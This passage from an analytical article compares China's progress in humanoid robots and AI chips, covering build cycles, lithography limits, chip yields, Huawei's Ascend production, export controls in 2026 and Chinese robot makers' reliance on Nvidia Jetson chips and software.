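| New version of a circuit board, China | 1–2 weeks |
| AI chip at TSMC | About 3 months |
| AI chip at SMIC | About 8 months |

The shorter times are mostly best cases, but the differences are so large that using typical times would change the ranking little. If engineers had to see each finished chip before starting the next, they would get at most 12 chips in three years from TSMC and four from SMIC, even if design took no time. A robot maker with a 12-day build cycle would complete 91 builds in the same period.

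Chip designers therefore do most of their testing in simulation before tape-out. They can also have the factory set aside half-finished wafers, so that fixing a fault in the upper layers of wiring takes less time and only a few new masks. Factories run thousands of wafers at once and inspect them along the way, so process engineers can try many changes in parallel, but they can't quickly find out how a change affects the finished chip.

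### Lithography machines and defects

The machine that projects light through the mask largely determines how small a chip's details can be. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin mass production with EUV until around 2019. Hundreds of specialised suppliers contribute to each machine, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

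Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made ones until after 2030. SMIC uses older machines that print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To print finer details than one exposure allows, it splits a layer's pattern among several masks and prints them one after another. Every extra pass adds time, expense and another chance of misalignment. Even with this method, SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does in the process for Nvidia's next chips.

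Defects make large chips especially difficult. If they are spread randomly over the wafer, the share of chips without one is:

yield = e^(−defect density × area)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same defect density to larger dies (the individual pieces of silicon in a package).

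| Die | Area | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| One of the two main dies in the Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| One of the two main dies in the older Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| A die close to the largest possible size | 800 mm² | 12% |

These yields are illustrative, as Tom's Hardware says only that SMIC's real yields are substantially lower than TSMC's. On these assumptions, making the dies smaller roughly doubles the working silicon from each wafer, which is probably why Huawei did so when it moved more production from TSMC to SMIC. The smaller dies also leave each Ascend with about half the processor area of a B300, which accounts for part of Nvidia's lead in speed.

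Memory limits Huawei's output more than low yield does, according to Epoch AI, and a calculation of the wafers needed supports this view. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35 percent yield, about 50 of them would work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Huawei's estimated 1.07 million Ascend 950s would therefore need about 42,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, though phone makers and other customers need some of that capacity.

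Huawei hopes to get around its lack of EUV machines by stacking processor layers, a method it calls LogicFolding. It will practise on phone chips for several years before using the method in an Ascend AI chip in 2030. At the example's defect density, about half of two-layer phone chips would have two good layers, compared with 1 or 2 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Phone chips also run much cooler, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones. Huawei is using scale on an easier product to learn to make a harder one, much as suppliers of drone and phone parts learned skills they later used for robots. Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers two years earlier, in 2028.

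### Hardware around the chip

Chinese companies do much better with the equipment that surrounds an accelerator. Innolight is the world's largest maker of optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light so that chips in different racks can exchange data. Factories in China make more than half of the world's circuit boards by value. Both products come in many versions, and a customer can replace one supplier's module with another's that meets the same standard.

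Huawei benefits from this strength when it links weak chips into large systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips, mainly with optical links between racks, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips with copper. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 Ascend chips in late 2026. Epoch AI considers such systems the area where Huawei is most competitive.

CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. In the 8,192-chip system, data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how much this congestion slows real work.

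China's position is weaker in finished AI products than in many of their parts. Foxconn, Quanta and other Taiwanese companies assemble most servers for Nvidia's chips, although some of their factories are in mainland China. The American company Meta was the leading seller of AI glasses in 2025, but Chinese contractors such as Goertek did much of the manufacturing. China's share of both products would be larger if measured by factories rather than brands.

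### Does the length of a trial explain where China leads?

Comparing robots with AI chips suggests that China leads where trials are short and parts are interchangeable, and lags where trials are long and a few companies hold most of the know-how. This pattern looks less reliable when more products are included. The table's labels are approximate.

| Product | Slowest part of learning | Can Chinese companies buy the best production machines? | China's position |
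|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid bodies | Days to weeks for a new version | Yes | Leads |
| Circuit boards | Weeks | Yes | Leads in volume |
| AI servers | Weeks | Yes | Behind Taiwan |
| Precision reducers | Months of fatigue testing | Mostly | Behind Japan but catching up |
| Electric-car batteries | Years to tune a production line | Yes | Leads |
| LCD screens | Years to build and tune a factory | Yes | Leads |
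| AI chips | Months per trial, years to tune a process | No | Far behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | Months per trial, years to tune a process | Only some of them | Far behind |

Batteries are the clearest exception. Their production lines take years to tune, yet China's CATL and BYD make more than half of the world's electric-car batteries, helped by subsidies and a protected home market. LCD screens have a similar history, with expensive factories, years of losses and heavy support from local governments.

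Precision reducers fit the rule only partly. Japanese companies still lead and fatigue tests take a long time, but Leaderdrive and other Chinese makers have gained ground without having to develop every factory machine from scratch. Servers also fit poorly. They are assembled from standard parts on a short schedule, which should favour China, but Taiwanese companies have the advantage of long relationships with American customers and early access to Nvidia's designs.

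Access to equipment fits the table better than the length of a trial does. Chinese companies lead in batteries and screens, which take years to master, but not in the two products for which they can't buy all the best equipment. Eight examples are too few to prove this, and China would lag in AI chips under either explanation.

Taiwan also suggests that dense supply chains help with more than quick trials. TSMC, chip designers, packaging companies and suppliers of masks and chemicals work within a few hours' drive of one another. Having experts on an expensive machine nearby is valuable when it stops in the middle of a months-long process. But the designers can be far away, as with Nvidia, which develops its chips mainly in California. Two days of air freight add only about 2 percent to the three months a chip spends in the factory, but would triple the wait for a robot part that a workshop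 can make in a day.

### Export controls and slow learning

China was behind in chipmaking before the broad American controls of October 2022. SMIC began mass production of 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC introduced a comparable process. Neither process needed EUV machines. Less experience, less know-how and smaller investment explain that lag better than the later controls do.

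China was much stronger in chip design than in chip manufacturing. Huawei evidently could design competitive chips when foreign factories made them. In 2020, it launched a phone processor made with TSMC's newest process in the same month that Apple's equivalent reached customers. US restrictions then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Its later Ascend 910C still contained Korean memory and processor dies from TSMC, which Huawei obtained through another company.

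The controls also lengthen SMIC's eight-month cycle, because it can't buy EUV machines and needs extra printing passes without them. Queues and inexperience may also add time. An analyst who treats all eight months as inherent to chipmaking will underestimate the effect of the controls.

Packaging, which joins finished dies and memory into one device, is one of China's relative strengths in the chip industry. Chinese packaging companies have decades of experience, and they can still buy most of the machines that bond dies together. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. China's relative strength in packaging suggests that export controls matter, but some packaging trials are also shorter than a full run through a chip factory, which could explain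 part of the difference.

Export controls and long development cycles reinforce each other. The controls turned China's existing lag into a shortage it couldn't fix by buying from abroad, and the shortage lasts because replacements take so long to develop. Banning a machine that took ASML more than a decade to bring into mass production can hold an industry back for years, while a ban on a product that engineers can redesign in two weeks gives foreign rivals only a short reprieve.

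### The Nvidia computers inside Chinese robots

Chinese robot makers also depend on American chips, but in a different way. MERICS lists Unitree, UBTech, Galbot, EngineAI and AgiBot among the first companies to receive Nvidia's Jetson Thor. According to The Standard's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots to protect US AI buildout*, Unitree has also formed a partnership to use Nvidia's Blackwell chip as a robot's brain.

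Many companies also use Nvidia's Isaac software before they build a robot. Isaac Sim simulates a robot and its surroundings, and Isaac Lab trains many copies of the robot at once. Unitree uses Isaac Lab to teach its robots complex movements, and Galbot used Isaac Sim to produce a collection of simulated hand grasps. Nvidia designed both programs for its own graphics chips, so a company that uses them usually needs those chips in its training computers as well.

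Replacing the computer in the robot looks easier than replacing a data-centre accelerator. It doesn't need HBM, and its chip can be much smaller. Suppose China made 100,000 humanoids in a year, the industry ministry's forecast for 2026, and each needed one chip the size of Huawei's phone processor:

- Working chips per wafer: about 459 × 70 percent ≈ 320
- Wafers needed: 100,000 ÷ 320 ≈ 310

That is about half a percent of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity for one month. Rockchip already supplies the processor in a version of Unitree's G1. Huawei and D-Robotics, a Chinese company that grew out of the car-chip maker Horizon Robotics, sell computers for robots.

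Software is the harder part of replacing Nvidia's Jetson chips. A company that switches to a Chinese chip has to revise its programs, adapt its AI models and retest the robot, and the new chip may be slower, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). A small program for walking should transfer easily, but a large vision-language-action model is more likely to run too slowly or need retraining. For simulation, companies can use MuJoCo, a free program from Google DeepMind that also runs on non-Nvidia chips, but they would have to rebuild some of their virtual robots and training tools.

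### American chip rules in late 2026

The United States loosened its export policy in January 2026 before later tightening it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. Tom's Hardware reported months later that Nvidia still hadn't delivered any H200s under the new policy. Washington required customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

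The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, then clarified on May 31 that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is located, according to the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). Chinese developers could still rent computing power from foreign-owned data centres.

A new rule on November 16 targeted those rentals. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). The rule is interim, and Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026). Two weeks later, Nvidia announced tighter checks on its own exports (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*,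 2026). Congress was considering further restrictions.

The November rule could hurt Chinese robot companies that rent foreign computing power to train large models. It should matter less for walking and dancing, which take little computing to learn. It also gives Chinese developers another reason to buy Ascend chips, but Huawei can't make many more until it has more memory.

Jetson computers have not been a focus of American controls. EconoTimes reported on November 30 that officials were considering rules for them but had not decided which models, if any, to include. It named no source, so the rules may never appear.

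From December 29, China will also require export licences for robot simulation software and systems for training AI models, according to ChinaTechNews. The decision shows that Beijing considers the software worth protecting, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers could do without Nvidia's Isaac.

A ban on Jetson sales would test whether short build cycles make an industry harder to stop. Chinese robot makers would have to replace a circuit board and its software, both of which they can revise in weeks, while SMIC would only have to make a small chip. If the robot makers recovered within a year, while Huawei was still short of memory and advanced chips, that would support the argument. If their robots stayed worse for several years, Nvidia's software would be a more serious obstacle than one would expect from the hardware alone.
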